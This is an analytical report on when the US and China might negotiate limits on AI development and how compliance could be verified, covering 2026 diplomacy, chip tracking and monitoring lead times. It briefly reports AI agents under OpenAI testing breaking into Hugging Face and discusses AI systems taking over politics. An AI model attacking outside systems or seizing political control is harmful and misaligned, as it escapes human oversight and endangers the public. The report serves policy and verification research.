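A forecast that counts years from a trigger gives a date only once the trigger has happened. If governments became frightened enough in July 2026, Guest's four years would end in July 2030. If they are not yet that frightened, the four years have not started, and nobody knows when they will.

| If the count began in | One to two years gives | Guest's four years give | Guest's 90% interval gives |
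|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2023 | Late 2024 to late 2025 | Late 2027 | Late 2025 to late 2031 |
| July 2026 | July 2027 to July 2028 | July 2030 | July 2028 to July 2034 |
| January 2028 (an invented example) | January 2029 to January 2030 | January 2032 | January 2030 to January 2036 |

These dates assume that serious talks follow the trigger, which Guest thought only 40% likely. If the trigger happened in 2023, the Bristol report's first guess of one to two years was too short.

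### The estimates from 2023

The Bristol report estimates a 44% chance that American policy elites were already at a "risk awareness moment" in 2023, meaning they were worried enough for extreme measures to be possible. For Chinese elites, it gives 54% in its summary and 57% in the main text. It also estimates a 60% chance that the moment would come by 2026 if it had not come already.

To reach the first two figures, the author weighted reasons for and against in Guesstimate, an online tool for calculating with uncertain numbers. For the United States, the reasons in favour included warnings from the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Max Tegmark, Senate testimony by the heads of AI companies, and a growing number of worried senators. The reasons against were doubts about whether AI could cause extinction and a lack of political will for measures like CHARTS. The author chose the weights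 by judgement, so the ranges around the results, 35–53% for the United States and 45–68% for China, reflect the author's own uncertainty rather than data.

Neither estimate covers the public. Researchers disagree about how much ordinary Americans' opinions affect policy, and the only Chinese survey the author found, from 2021, was not about extreme risks. In it, 56% of respondents called AI beneficial and 13% called it harmful. But Guest's four-year period starts from a trigger among the public as well as elites.

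The American list has a logical problem. If there was no political will for anything like CHARTS in 2023, then almost by definition the moment had not come, even if many senators were worried. The author nevertheless treated the lack of will as one reason among several, which the others could outweigh.

The Chinese figure also looks too high. It relied partly on China's existing rules for algorithms and on how easily an authoritarian government can impose new ones. Both suggest that Beijing could act quickly if it were alarmed, but there was little direct evidence that it was: the diplomat Zhang Jun had called at the United Nations for human control of AI, and Zeng Yi, an adviser to the science ministry, had warned the UN about existential risks.

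The chance that both countries had reached the moment also depends on how the two moments were linked. It was about 25% (0.44 × 0.57) if they were independent, and could have been as high as 44% if the American moment never came without the Chinese one.

The absence of serious talks in the three years since then is modest evidence against a 2023 start. Guest's numbers give a 60% chance that such talks would never follow even if the count had begun. For someone who thought in 2023 that it was 44% likely to have begun, seeing no talks lowers that to about 32%. The definition of the trigger gives a stronger reason for doubt, because it requires American policy elites to be ready for extreme measures. Donald Trump's administration began by opposing any regulation of AI, which is hard to square with those elites having been ready since 2023.

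The 60% estimate is more interesting to check, because its author explained what might bring the moment about. Four developments were on the list:

- **Serious incidents.** In July 2026 AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.
- **Large jumps in capability.** The author gave GPT-5 and GPT-6 as possible examples, and OpenAI has since released both.
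- **Influential people calling for a moratorium.** Amodei and others have called for slower progress, which is milder.
- **Senior legislators with a vivid sense of how AI could cause extinction.** This is hard to observe from outside.

At least two of the expected causes have occurred, and a third has partly occurred. It is much less clear whether they have had the expected effect. If the author was right about the causes but Washington and Beijing are still not ready to restrict AI, incidents and new models frighten governments less than many people in AI safety assumed in 2023.

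### From Geneva to Washington

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI risk in Geneva in May 2024. The Americans complained about China's misuse of AI, the Chinese complained about American technology restrictions, and the two sides announced no agreement. That November, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The two governments held no second round of the Geneva talks before Biden left office.

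Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026. The clearest result was a Board of Trade, which *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) attributes to the summit. The two leaders announced a channel for AI incidents only when they met again in Washington four months later.

The AI talks that led to the September announcement grew out of trade negotiations. On 24 September a spokesperson for China's commerce ministry told reporters that the two sides had held their "first dialogue" on AI during the eighth round of their economic and trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). It was the first only within those consultations, since the two countries had already held AI talks in Geneva two years earlier. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had focused on the incident channel in meetings with Chinese officials the weekend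 before the summit, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026).

Trump and Xi spoke about AI quite differently at the White House. Trump had posted that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is", and argued that free development would preserve America's edge. Xi said both countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) calls this the first time they had jointly addressed warnings from technology executives and some American policymakers that AI could threaten humanity.

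The formal result was modest. The American text is the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* quotes the AI passages from both the American and Chinese texts. Both texts give the purpose of the dialogue as "to exchange views on risks and benefits". Neither government committed to slowing down, or even to negotiating a slowdown.

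At the summit, the US and Chinese governments agreed to set up an AI channel and to speed up work on crisis communications between their armed forces. The News International's *Was AI the real breakthrough at Xi-Trump summit?* (2026) reports that analysts thought the AI channel might matter more in the long run than the extension of the tariff truce. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports no major breakthrough, but says that analysts valued the new working groups because they could stop disputes from escalating. These judgements are compatible, because a channel can be very useful in an emergency without bringing a limit on AI any closer.

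### Shenzhen and the November session

The next round of the dialogue was due in November, and for weeks the governments gave few details. On 8 October, a reporter asked China's foreign ministry when the first meeting would take place and whether senior officials would attend. The ministry suggested asking the department in charge, according to *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？*, a Chinese financial news item from 华尔街见闻.

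A social media account linked to China's state broadcaster was more forthcoming. In 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, it reported that people involved in Chinese-American AI cooperation were more optimistic than they had been a few months earlier. A person connected with the Chinese negotiating side said that September had been too rushed for specifics, so the two countries planned to take them up in November. The account suggested three topics:

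1. How to classify AI risks, including which kinds of behaviour by a model count as a serious loss of control.
2. Which incidents each side must report, how soon, with what information, and what happens if it doesn't.
3. How to bring more countries into the discussion.

An agreement on the second topic would go beyond an exchange of views, because it would give each government a duty and some consequence for ignoring it. Agreeing on the first could save time later, since a treaty banning dangerous development would need agreed definitions of much the same things. But the two governments could settle all three topics without restricting any training runs.

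Bessent described a similar agenda on 10 November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release and to avoid "a misunderstanding between our two systems". A week later, public statements still did not specify who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

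Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen for about an hour on 19 November. Trump told NBC afterwards that they had discussed AI and thought at least minimum guardrails would be good, but had not defined "minimum" (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026). The next day Bessent announced the understanding that humans should stay involved in military decisions.

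The scope of this understanding is unclear. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes Bessent saying first that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes, then referring only to "major military actions". An AI system that chose targets for a small drone attack on its own might violate the first version but not the second.

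The official Chinese account does not mention military decisions. *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (杨 and 王, 2026), written for the state news agency Xinhua, reports that Xi called for closer coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control. It also reports that the two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for "constructive strategic stability", their name for the new relationship, but does not describe what the plan would do about AI. Xi may well have agreed to what Bessent described, but an understanding that only one government has described in public is a weak commitment, even compared with the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons.

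There is no sign that the promised November session took place separately from the summit. On 24 November, a caption in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (财新网, 2026), an opinion article in the Chinese business outlet Caixin, still described the next dialogue as scheduled for that month. By early December neither government seemed to have announced a session or published any results from one. Officials may have met privately, or the governments may count the leaders' conversation in Shenzhen as the promised exchange. Diplomatic meetings are often delayed, so a delay would not mean much by itself, though it would be odd if both governments thought AI was an emergency.

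### The break-in as a trigger

If the count began in 2026, the most natural starting point is the break-in at Hugging Face in July. Amodei cited the agents' attacks as one of his two reasons for slowing down. Within about two months, the United States and China had agreed to warn each other of AI incidents, whereas the United States and the Soviet Union took eight months after the Cuban missile crisis to agree on a hotline. The state-linked Chinese account justified the warning channel by saying that both countries would need to know at once if a model escaped or went out of control, which is roughly what happened in July.

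The order of events does not prove that the break-in caused the agreement. Neither government mentions the break-in in its published wording on the channel. Trump and Xi had other reasons to meet in September, and officials preparing a friendly summit look for things their leaders can announce. A channel for warnings is a good candidate because it requires little of either government. The two countries might well have set one up in 2026 without the break-in.

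The comparison with the hotline also makes the 2026 agreement look better than it should. The 1963 agreement set out how the link would work, whereas in September 2026 the United States and China agreed only that a channel should exist. A fairer comparison would use the date when officials in both capitals can use the channel.

China may also have felt less threatened by the July 2026 attack than the Soviet Union's neighbours did by Chernobyl. Chernobyl's fallout reached Sweden within days, whereas in July 2026 an American company's agents attacked another American company's platform. A Chinese official could easily have concluded that American companies were careless, rather than that advanced AI was too dangerous for anyone to build. Someone in Washington who mostly worried about China could have concluded, just as narrowly, that OpenAI needed better security.

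A clearer sign of a trigger would be if either government changed what it was willing to give up. After Chernobyl, frightened governments promised to warn each other of accidents without giving up any reactors. The promise of an AI warning channel two months after the break-in may show a similar degree of alarm, real but well short of what CHARTS would need.

### Did the count begin in 2026?

One argument that the count began in 2026 is how much changed within a few months. Biden's last eight months in office passed without a second round of the Geneva talks. In 2026, AI went from a side issue in trade negotiations to a subject the leaders discussed themselves, and Trump, who in September wanted to leave AI exactly as it was, accepted minimum guardrails in November. Guest did not require the trigger to be sudden, so these changes could be early signs of a shift that will be obvious in hindsight.

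Alternatively, both governments may be managing a competition they intend to win. Even rivals who don't fear AI itself want to avoid a war that starts because one of them mistakes a runaway program for an attack, so they would want a communication channel and would say that humans should control weapons. Bessent's explanation that the dialogue should prevent misunderstandings fits this reading well.

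The events of 2024 also support the second reading. The two governments held AI talks and made a statement about human control of weapons that year, long before the break-in, when hardly anyone thought their leaders were ready for extreme measures. If governments take such steps even when they aren't frightened, the steps are weak evidence of fear. Xi's wording isn't new either, since Zhang Jun had made the same point about human control at the UN by 2023.

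Even the faster pace in 2026 has another explanation. Trump and Xi were meeting often because of trade. Their tariff truce runs only until 10 January 2027, and the AI talks took place within the trade consultations. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, told Ng that farm trade was easier to advance than contentious subjects such as AI and chip exports, and that the two sides might want to start there. This is consistent with both governments treating AI as one item on a long agenda.

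American restrictions on chips are weak evidence of whether the United States fears AI, since one would expect them both from a frightened government without a deal and from a confident one that wants to win. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen summit, the Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centres that Chinese companies rent. This is unfriendly, and it makes a deal harder if China sees it as containment. But a government that feared AI might do the same, because without an agreement a larger American lead leaves more time to slow down safely. CHARTS itself would keep chips away from countries that had not joined.

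Bessent's reasons favour the confident version. He said that American companies had to keep their technological lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, and that China was probably "many years behind" in making its own chips. He also said that the agreement on military decisions had nothing to do with competition. An official who wanted both countries to slow down would have no reason to separate the two subjects.

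China had the opposite complaint, that the United States might shut it out. On 16 November a reporter asked China's foreign ministry about an AI supply-chain pact between the United States and nine other countries. The spokesperson, Mao Ning, called AI the common wealth of humanity and criticised "closed and exclusive" circles (曾, 2026, *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通*). A country that mostly wants access to AI could accept limits in exchange for it, as Guest's idea of side payments suggests. But the complaint is about who gets the technology, and does not suggest that China wants less of it.

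Trump's position is the strongest evidence against a count that began in 2026. On the day he met Xi in Shenzhen, he said in a speech that he opposed strong regulation of AI and would not allow it, according to BigGo Finance. The United States can hardly adopt extreme measures while its president rejects much weaker ones.

A risk awareness moment might be said to concern policy elites in general, not just Trump, and for some measures that distinction matters. Congress could in principle pass a law that he disliked, and his party had just done badly in the midterm elections. But only the president can open negotiations with China on behalf of the United States, so for a bilateral agreement the views of Trump and the people he listens to matter most. The worried executives and policymakers could change his mind, and Kokotajlo's example of the order against one of Anthropic's models shows that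 his administration can reverse itself quickly. Until he changes his mind, the United States has at most an alarmed industry and a divided political class.

Much less is known about the Chinese side. Xi has repeatedly said in public that AI should remain under human control, but he has not said that he would give up any capability in order to keep it there. Kokotajlo has the impression that Chinese leaders do not take loss of control very seriously. If he is right, their calmer and more cooperative tone could be because they believe China's position will improve with time.

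On balance, the second reading fits the record better. Most of the steps taken so far would have made sense without any fear of losing control of AI, and Trump's statements would make little sense if American leaders felt that fear strongly. The shift may still be under way but incomplete, in which case the count might begin in 2027, after another incident or a few more frightening results. Observers might then be tempted to backdate the trigger to July 2026, just as historians can pick the right shock once they know a treaty followed.

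### What would settle it

The strongest evidence would be an announcement that both governments had instructed delegations to negotiate a limit on their own AI development. The wording of the instructions would matter more than the rank of the delegates, because a delegation that may only "exchange views" cannot make concessions. Governments that only wanted to manage their competition would have little reason to grant a mandate to negotiate a limit.

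They might still do so for show. The superpowers spent years proposing disarmament plans that each knew the other would reject. So a mandate would be more convincing if it came with a sacrifice, such as a halt to the largest training runs during the talks. Eisenhower sent this kind of signal in 1958 when he offered to stop nuclear tests during negotiations. A halt by even one country would show that extreme measures had become possible there, although Guest's forecast depends on both countries.

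Some other developments would be easier to achieve and would say less:

| Event | If governments fear losing control of AI | If they only manage competition |
|---|---|---|
| Another round of the dialogue | Likely | Likely |
| Agreed rules on which incidents to report | Likely | Fairly likely |
| A shared duty to test models before release | Likely | Possible |
| A mandate to negotiate limits on development | Fairly likely | Unlikely |
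| A halt to large training runs during talks | Possible | Very unlikely |

The shared duty to test models is the hardest of these to interpret. In the Caixin article, Gilad Abiri proposes that the two countries next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Both governments might want such a rule for ordinary reasons, since unsafe products harm customers and embarrass companies. The rule would apply to release, so a company could keep building more capable models as long as it didn't release them. But if developers had to stop training after a failed test, the rule would begin to resemble CHARTS.

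The next serious incident would also be a useful test of whether the count has begun. It clearly would have if the two countries stopped similar systems everywhere until they understood what had gone wrong. If one country warned the other through the new channel and both then just fixed the problem, the channel would have served as a tool for managing competition.

A mandate to negotiate could settle in a day whether the trigger has happened, but a lack of talks is only weak evidence that it hasn't and would leave the question open for years. Guest expected talks to start within months of a risk awareness moment, so if the moment came in July 2026, talks should open by around the middle of 2027. But Guest also thought that serious talks would follow in only 40% of cases. Someone who now thinks there is a 50% chance that the moment came in 2026, and sees no talks by mid-2027, should therefore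 lower that estimate only to about 38%.

Trump and Xi are due to meet for a fourth time in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. They could issue a mandate there, but the tariff cuts and the truce that expires in January will probably take up most of the meeting. If they set a date for the delayed AI session but say nothing about limits, it would still be unclear whether the trigger has already happened.

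## How long verification takes to prepare

If Trump and Xi agreed in Miami to negotiate a limit on AI development, their inspectors would not yet have the equipment to check compliance. In August 2026 IFP, an American think tank, estimated that barely 50 people worldwide were working on technical AI verification, and called that count optimistic. The two governments could still sign an agreement, but each might refuse to act on it until it could verify the other's compliance. Guest thought this was the most likely cause of any long delay after signature.

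Which checks are available also affects what governments can agree on. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* predicts that the rules the United States and China discuss will depend largely on how well each side can verify them. IFP warns that without better tools, an agreement to "pace" AI could turn into an agreement to pause it, because a shutdown is the easiest thing to check.

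Any checks would have to work against a government that was trying to cheat. Scher and Thiergart assume such a government might spend billions of dollars on evasion, and want checks that would make a forbidden training run take more than 100 times as long. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) finds similar problems in nuclear treaties, where inspectors also faced powerful adversaries, had to protect secrets, and tried to account for dual-use items across a whole country. It adds that states probably wouldn't accept checks as costly for AI as for nuclear weapons, at least until they took the danger more seriously.

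### Five tasks and their lead times

Most of the times in this table come from Scher and Thiergart, who finished their report in November 2024 and posted it in June 2025. The times run from the start of serious work and assume that governments cooperate.

| Task | Method | Time to prepare |
|---|---|---|
| Declare data centres | A register of sites, owners and chips, with satellite images as a check | Under a year |
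| Trace existing chips | Sales records, inspections, intelligence and whistleblowers | No firm estimate |
| Inspect sites | Counting chips by their unique identifiers | Under a year |
| | Joint monitoring of everything that enters or leaves | Under two years |
| Monitor what chips do | Slow cables that prevent large training runs | Little new technology |
| | Secure devices fitted beside existing chips | Two to three years |
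| | New chips with built-in security | Three to five years |
| Watch chip factories | Inspectors, cameras and interviews with staff | Little new technology |

Declaring data centres is probably the easiest task. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists the amount and rough location of computing power among the things states can verify now or soon. Rodriguez and Cox (2026) report Kokotajlo's view that about 99% of the computing power relevant to AI is in large data centres that governments could declare. Satellite images offer an independent check, as FAS's *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* points out. But the images are unlikely to show whether a data centre contains AI chips, and analysts may confuse data centres with other industrial buildings.

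Tracing the remaining chips is harder, because millions exist and nobody has kept a central record of them. According to Astral Codex Ten, Plan A bases its figure of 98.5% on two ways of finding chips. The largest data centres use too much electricity to hide easily, and investigators would look for the other chips through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC.

Plan A's supplement on covert projects estimates that a competent Chinese effort begun a year before the deal could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power (80% interval) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. This estimate, which a commenter quotes under *Additional research for Plan A*, assumes that the United States carries out its side of the plan competently. The 98.5% figure leaves 1.5% untraced, which is close to the pessimistic end of the range.

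Smuggling gives some reason to doubt the customer records. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's computing power. China could declare these chips under an agreement, but the United States would have trouble telling whether the declaration was complete, because the highest estimate is more than five times the lowest.

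The same 660,000 chips are only about 0.3% of the world total in Plan A's scenario, which has roughly 200 million H100-equivalents by the start of 2029. Whether such a small share matters depends on the agreement's limit. By Scher and colleagues' estimate of chip speed, 6,600 H100s, or 1% of Epoch AI's middle estimate, could exceed the MIRI draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in about two days. A limit that low therefore requires tracing almost every chip, whereas Plan A can tolerate some hidden chips as long as a secret project stays too small to catch up.

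New chips are much easier to track, because fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced ones. Inspectors could record each chip as it left the factory and track it to a declared site. If the world's stock of chips doubled every year, chips made before inspections began would make up only an eighth of the stock three years later. Those untraced chips would still exist, but a cheater would have a smaller share of the total and more trouble replacing them.

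### Finding out what the chips are doing

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they have to confirm that nobody is using them for a banned training run. The simplest way is to turn the chips off, but this would also stop services that businesses and hospitals may depend on.

A less drastic method relies on the fact that training a model requires much faster connections between chips than running a finished one. During training, chips constantly send each other corrections to the model, while a chip answering a user's question in text has much less to send. Inspectors could divide a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and slow ones between groups. Companies could still serve customers, but a large training run would be too inefficient to be practical. Inspectors would need physical access and cameras but would not have to see any code.

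Scher and Thiergart consider slow cables one of the best methods if governments need verification soon, and If Anyone Builds It's *Article VII* also proposes them. But slow connections might prevent companies from offering lawful services that use images or video. Researchers are also learning to train models across distant sites with less communication, which could eventually defeat the method. *A system overview* predicts that checking only broad totals, such as the share of computing power used for training, will not be enough.

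Inspectors could learn more by checking a log of everything the chips did. They would choose a few entries and rerun them in a data centre that both countries trusted. If the results matched, the log would probably be accurate, and inspectors could calculate how much computing time it left unexplained.

Suppose a data centre has 10,000 H100s, which provide 300,000 chip-days in a 30-day month, and the log accounts for 295,000 of them. The missing 5,000 would not be enough for a run of 10²⁴ FLOP, which takes about 11,200, but three months of the same gap would be. Because small gaps add up, inspectors would have to keep checking and could tolerate only small errors.

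The working paper's design would record enough evidence to tie each use of a model to a particular piece of hardware and a particular time. But re-running the work requires access to code and trained models, which a government may guard as closely as the location of its nuclear weapons. Both countries would have to believe that the trusted data centre could not leak the code or models.

Secure devices beside the chips could reduce the need for such access. Each device would be a small processor that monitors or restricts an AI chip. A tamper-proof case would enclose both and could destroy the chip if someone broke in. Scher and Thiergart estimate that developing the devices would take one to two years, and that mass-producing and installing them would take another year. Building the same security into new AI chips would take three to five years, and those chips would make up most of the world's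 stock more than a year after that.

In July 2026, Plan A estimated that its monitoring technology would take one to two years. Scher and Thiergart had given the same figure for developing secure devices twenty months earlier. The two estimates may not cover exactly the same equipment, but the finish date has evidently not come much closer. A two-year estimate is little help in predicting when the technology will be ready if hardly anyone has started work on it.

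Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* says the field now has pilot systems as well as plans. But Friedman reports that Plan A's own assessment rates core work on inspections, accurate reporting and large-scale monitoring as either not started or not on track. He objects that the scenario goes from immature prototypes to near-total accounting in about three years. Three years is roughly the sum of Scher and Thiergart's estimates for development and installation, so the timeline isn't absurd, but it leaves almost no time for engineers to start again if a design fails.

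### The delay after signature

States can follow an agreement before anyone can verify that they are doing so, so Guest's 70% chance that states would be following CHARTS within six months of signing it need not conflict with these lead times. Guest expected fear to make them start almost immediately, perhaps even during the talks. Guest also assumed that negotiators would have enough time to settle how verification would work, but had not checked how long this took in past cases. Guest thought two more months of research might have moved the 70% to anywhere between 40% and 80%.

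The Bristol report estimates that oversight would take 6 to 12 months to start working in practice, with the first audit after about six months. If companies had cooperated and officials had prepared, the estimate falls to 1 to 3 months. These estimates are intuitions, but the report supports them by noting that the Chemical Weapons Convention's inspection body began work soon after the convention entered into force.

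That example can be misleading, because states had more than four years to prepare between signing the convention in 1993 and its entry into force in 1997. The case doesn't show that inspectors need four years, since much of that time was spent waiting for ratifications, a delay that two frightened governments could avoid. It does show that a quick start may depend on work done before the official start date.

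The next table applies each estimate to a hypothetical agreement that states sign in January 2030. It assumes that nobody has begun developing the monitoring equipment and that, except in the last row, the agreement enters into force immediately.

| Estimate | What would have happened | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Bristol report, with preparation | Enforcement has begun | February to April 2030 |
| Guest (70% likely) | The agreement is in force or states mostly follow it | By July 2030 |
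| Bristol report, without preparation | Oversight works in practice | July 2030 to January 2031 |
| Plan A | Monitoring technology is ready | January 2031 to January 2032 |
| Scher and Thiergart | Secure devices are in place beside existing chips | January 2032 to January 2033 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention's pace | The agreement enters into force | April 2034 |

All of these could be roughly right about the same agreement, though the last would contradict Guest if states also waited to follow the terms. The worrying period is from mid-2030 to 2032 or 2033, when each government might be keeping its promise without being able to prove it.

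### Verifying first or signing first

Governments could avoid having to trust each other by refusing to sign until the verification equipment worked, but AI companies would then keep training larger models for another two or three years. Engineers would also struggle to finish the preparations, because they can't install devices in a rival's data centres until the rival agrees to let them in.

Signing first would give inspectors that right and could stop the largest training runs immediately, but it would also give a cheater longer to hide chips. Plan A's range for diverted chips assumes that China starts diverting them a year before the deal. If inspectors did not arrive until a year after the deal, China would have had two years.

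A compromise is to sign with crude checks and replace them later. Governments could declare their chips on the day they signed, and inspectors could begin counting them within months. Data centres that had trained large models would either shut down or switch to slow cables. As the secure devices became available, companies could return to more kinds of work and inspectors could leave. Scher and Thiergart think physical access can often make up for missing technology, so an ambitious agreement may be feasible even if governments need it very soon.

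Plan A follows this order. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* says that if the verification research went badly, the plan would become riskier, slower and more expensive, but would still be preferable to the alternatives.

Inspectors without good equipment have to see more of each site, and what they see could help a spy. The two governments would have to accept this risk when they had only just begun to cooperate. IFP expects that an agreement reached today would need large-scale inspections or the closure of data centres, and that intelligence agencies would have to do much of the checking if a deal came before the verification technology was ready. Satellites, informants and chip sales records can help an agency find a large data centre without the owner's consent, but they are much less useful for finding out what the data centre is computing.

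### What governments could prepare now

The time that preparation would save depends on how long the talks take. Suppose that engineers need two years to develop the secure devices and one year to produce and install them, and that installation can begin only after states sign the agreement. The table shows how many years would pass between the trigger and working devices.

| Length of talks | Development starts at signature | Development starts at the trigger | Development is finished before the trigger |
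|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 3.25 | 3 | 1.25 |
| 1 year | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 years | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 years | 7 | 5 | 5 |

If talks take four years, as Guest expected, engineers can finish the devices during the talks, so starting earlier saves no time. Earlier work would still help negotiators by showing them what they could verify. If talks take three months, finishing the devices beforehand saves almost two years. People who expect a quick agreement therefore have the most reason to want this work done now, because without it verification would determine how long the whole process takes.

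Governments could also shorten the year needed to produce and install devices by stockpiling them, though they might have to replace the stockpile if the final terms required different measurements. Training inspectors and drafting their procedures would help regardless of the pace. By the Bristol report's figures, such preparation could save 3 to 11 months after an agreement takes effect.

IFP recommends that the US government and AI companies set up a consortium to pay for prototypes, provide hardware to test them on and build a pilot data centre whose activities outsiders could verify. It also suggests a contest in which teams make mock agreements about how to use small clusters of chips, then win prizes for cheating undetected or for catching a cheater. The contest seems especially useful because a device that works in a laboratory may fail when a government is determined to defeat it.

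The cost is small by the industry's standards. IFP says an ideal cluster for testing prototypes might cost tens of millions of dollars. Rodriguez and Cox estimate the cost of the first round of hardware for Plan A in the single-digit billions, and the added cost for each new data centre at perhaps 0.1–1%. Talent may be harder to find than money, although *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* says the field is short of both.

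Scher and Thiergart also propose starting early to track chips and their supply chain and to build data centres that rival countries could trust. The United States could begin some of the tracking alone. Harack (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, argues that near-term research and policy changes could make later agreements more likely by reducing the cost of verification and the security risks it creates.

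Devices that only Americans had designed and tested would save less time than the table suggests. Chinese engineers would have to check for themselves that the devices contained no backdoor for American intelligence, and American engineers would have the same worry about Chinese devices. IFP therefore wants the United States to use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures together. If Chinese engineers first see the devices after the trigger, they will spend some of the two years in the last column testing them again.

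## Whether an agreement can come before it stops being useful

Guest's estimate of four years would be soon enough if governments had ten years to act, but far too slow if they had two. Guest did not say how long they have, but the Bristol report concluded in 2023 that there was at least a 40% chance of having enough time to put CHARTS in place before it became useless. Since then, many forecasters have come to expect extremely capable AI within a few years rather than a couple of decades.

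### Three ways an agreement could become useless

The Bristol report counts from the arrival of transformative AI, meaning software that could raise the world's economic growth from 2–3% a year to more than 20%. It describes three developments that would make CHARTS useless:

| Development | Why CHARTS would stop working | Chance | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI outgrows its hardware | Algorithms become so efficient that controlling chips no longer limits AI | 20–40% | About two years before or after transformative AI |
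| Political takeover | AI systems dominate politics, and people can no longer regulate them | Over 80% | Within a year after transformative AI |
| Irreversible entanglement | The economy depends so heavily on AI that limits would be ruinous | 60–80% | About two years before transformative AI |

The chances add up to more than 100% because more than one of these things could happen. The 40% is a best guess, but the report's other estimates lead to a similar figure. Suppose the risk awareness moment comes in 2026, talks take four years and inspections take another year to start. The agreement would then start working in 2031. If entanglement comes two years before transformative AI, transformative AI would have to arrive after 2033 for the agreement to come in time. The report relied on a review of forecasts that gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2025 and 50% by 2045. A straight line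 between those points gives about a 74% chance that it arrives after 2033. Multiplying that by the report's 60% chance of a risk awareness moment by 2026 gives 44%.

Even with enough time, states might not reach an agreement. If serious talks follow in only 40% of cases, as Guest thought, a 40% chance of enough time means a 16% chance of an agreement that comes in time.

Entanglement sets the earliest deadline, but it is probably the weakest of the three. CHARTS restricts the training of new systems, so businesses could keep using those they already depended on. Governments also accepted enormous economic losses during the Covid pandemic. Dependence on AI would make a limit more expensive and give its opponents more money for lobbying, but a government that feared extinction might still accept the expense.

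In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) asks whether AI progress could keep accelerating with a fixed stock of chips, as better AI does more research and that research produces better AI. AI seems to have roughly doubled the speed of progress at Anthropic without running into a shortage of chips for experiments, which counts against predictions of an early bottleneck. But a shortage could still slow progress later, and some new algorithms may work only in very large training runs. Davidson therefore considers a runaway acceleration more likely than before but "far from inevitable".

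A runaway acceleration in AI progress would defeat an agreement that only stopped countries from adding more chips. But the acceleration would still need chips, so an agreement that shut down the research clusters could work until algorithms became efficient enough for a small hidden cluster to be dangerous.

Theft could also stop a slowdown from being useful, though the Bristol report does not list it. Paul Christiano, who helped invent the training of AI from human feedback and recently joined OpenAI's board, told Dwarkesh Patel in *Paul Christiano* (2026) that AI companies' security is too weak. He thinks that if they delayed a powerful system for safety reasons, someone might well steal it or the methods for building it. Theft by China would undermine a pause by American companies sooner than an agreement with China, because the agreement could still bind both governments. Neither the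 pause nor the agreement would bind a third country that obtained the system.

All these routes matter because they could lead to a point of no return. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, defines this as the time when human decisions can, for practical purposes, no longer change the outcome. He distinguishes it from the arrival of an AI with particular abilities, the moment humans drop out of AI research, and a visible takeover. Most published forecasts are about abilities, so they give only a rough idea of how long an agreement would remain useful.

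### How much time was left in late 2026

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures progress by the length of the tasks that models complete half the time, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that this length is doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models now reach up to 27 hours. If the trend continued, models would reach about 2,700 hours after two years of negotiations, or more than a year of one person's full-time work. After four years they would reach about 280,000 hours, or roughly 140 years of work.

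Nobody knows whether the trend will last that long, but the measured rate looks fairly solid. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data, allowing for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The task lengths could be wrong by a factor of 2.3, but at the current pace models improve by that much in a little over four months. If METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, the doubling time could also be wrong, and this has not been tested.

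A bigger uncertainty is whether success on these tasks carries over to research. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models do worse where success depends on judgement. When AI models designed evaluations, METR's staff considered none of them useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Choosing a research direction takes this kind of judgement, so AI might write nearly all of a company's code well before it could replace the company's researchers.

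METR also looked for an effect on AI research itself by examining Anthropic from the inside. It estimated that progress there was about twice as fast as in the past, and said that anything from 1.3 to 3 times would not be surprising. This evidence is striking, but outsiders can't check much of it. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

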